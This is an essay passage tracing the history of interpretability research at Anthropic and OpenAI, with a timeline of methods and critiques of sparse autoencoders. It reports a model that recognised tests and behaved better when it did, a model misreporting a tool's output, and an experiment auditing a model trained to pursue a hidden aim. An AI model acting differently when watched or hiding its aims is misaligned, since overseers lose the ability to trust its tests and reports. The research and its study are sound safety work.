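*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model thousands of times larger, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The team trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activity in the middle of the model, and used scaling laws to choose the settings. Tom Henighan, a senior author, had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI. Many features responded to the same idea in different languages and in pictures.

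The researchers could also strengthen a feature and watch the model's behaviour change. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations on any subject.

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) returned to circuits and traced them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of their prompts. Anthropic later released software that graphs these steps for models with public weights, and acknowledged that the graphs show them only partially.

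### The first release check

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and said that its safety tests had, for the first time, included techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field Olah's team works in. Its researchers had noticed that the model sometimes said during tests that it was probably being tested, which casts doubt on the other test results.

They compared the model's internal activity at different points in training and found that features connected with artificial or suspicious situations had grown stronger. When they suppressed some of these features and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising a test.

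There is no sign that this changed the decision to release the model. Anthropic treated the result mainly as a reason to make its tests more realistic. Still, the researchers learned something they could not have learned from reading responses, since a model may not mention its suspicions. This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without access to the model's weights.

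In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a more routine use of interpretability. Researchers used features and traced circuits to investigate faults found by other tests, such as the model misreporting a software tool's output.

### Why it took 56 months

| Date | Step | Model studied | Months from January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Transformer circuits | At most two layers, no ordinary neurons | 11 |
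| March 2022 | Induction heads | 34 models of different sizes | 14 |
| September 2022 | Superposition | Toy networks | 20 |
| October 2023 | Sparse autoencoder | One layer, 512 neurons | 33 |
| May 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet | 40 |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50 |
| September 2025 | Release check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 |

The first release check to use interpretability came 66 months after *Zoom In* and 56 months after January 2021, more than twice the 26 months that preference training took to reach Claude's customers. In May 2024, the public could briefly use a version of Claude that researchers had altered with interpretability, but this was a demonstration and had no bearing on whether a model was safe to sell. If that counts as production use, the lag from January 2021 falls to 40 months.

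Anthropic's interpretability work was slow because nobody had a working method to bring from OpenAI. Lack of attention was not the cause, since Olah was a co-founder, his team published within the first year, and the company kept funding the research although it earned nothing. By the end of 2020, preference training and scaling laws already worked at OpenAI, but its interpretability researchers had explained only parts of one image model, with a great deal of labour, and had no way around superposition. Anthropic's staff spent nearly three years finding one, and two more applying it to models that people use.

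### Interpretability at OpenAI after 2020

Most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped for a time after Olah left, but Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, were still at the company in May 2023. That month, its researchers tried to automate what the Circuits team had done by hand. They had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, then predict from the explanation when the neuron would fire. Only about 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Most neurons in a language model have no short explanation, as one would expect from the work on superposition.

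OpenAI also adopted sparse autoencoders, and in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, it published one with 16 million features for GPT-4. A year later, its researchers used the method to study why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject also misbehaves on others. They found a feature for a toxic character that became more active after this training.

By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed much the same tool at almost the same time, although only Anthropic had Olah, who led the 2020 team. Anthropic's publications had probably helped OpenAI catch up. Olah's move seems to have mattered most before the tool existed, when the research had produced few results and needed someone who believed it was worth continuing.

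### Doubts about its practical value

Researchers may read too much into the names they give features. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes the use of the method on a production model, but warns that a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives "a false sense of security". Researchers choose the label from the examples that activate the feature most, but the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

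The Circuits team had met the same difficulty with the curve detector, whose weak responses were far more common than its strong ones. They weighted responses by strength, since strong ones affect the rest of the network more. This is reasonable for explaining how a model works, but less so for a safety monitor, which has to handle every case where a feature is slightly active.

A second doubt is whether simpler methods work just as well. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The team was led by Neel Nanda, who had helped write Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits. It decided to make autoencoders a lower priority. OpenAI had already found that autoencoders lose a lot of information. When its researchers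 replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's version, the model did only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Defenders of the method reply that a probe can detect only what somebody has thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers did not have to decide in advance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be tracking whether a situation was real, because they could look at the features that had changed most. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic also trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The result is limited evidence for the method, because the successful teams also searched the training data and tried clever prompts, which could have revealed the aim without looking inside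 the model.

Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The published release checks are far from that goal. Researchers have used them to explain particular behaviours they had already suspected or noticed in a model that Anthropic then released.
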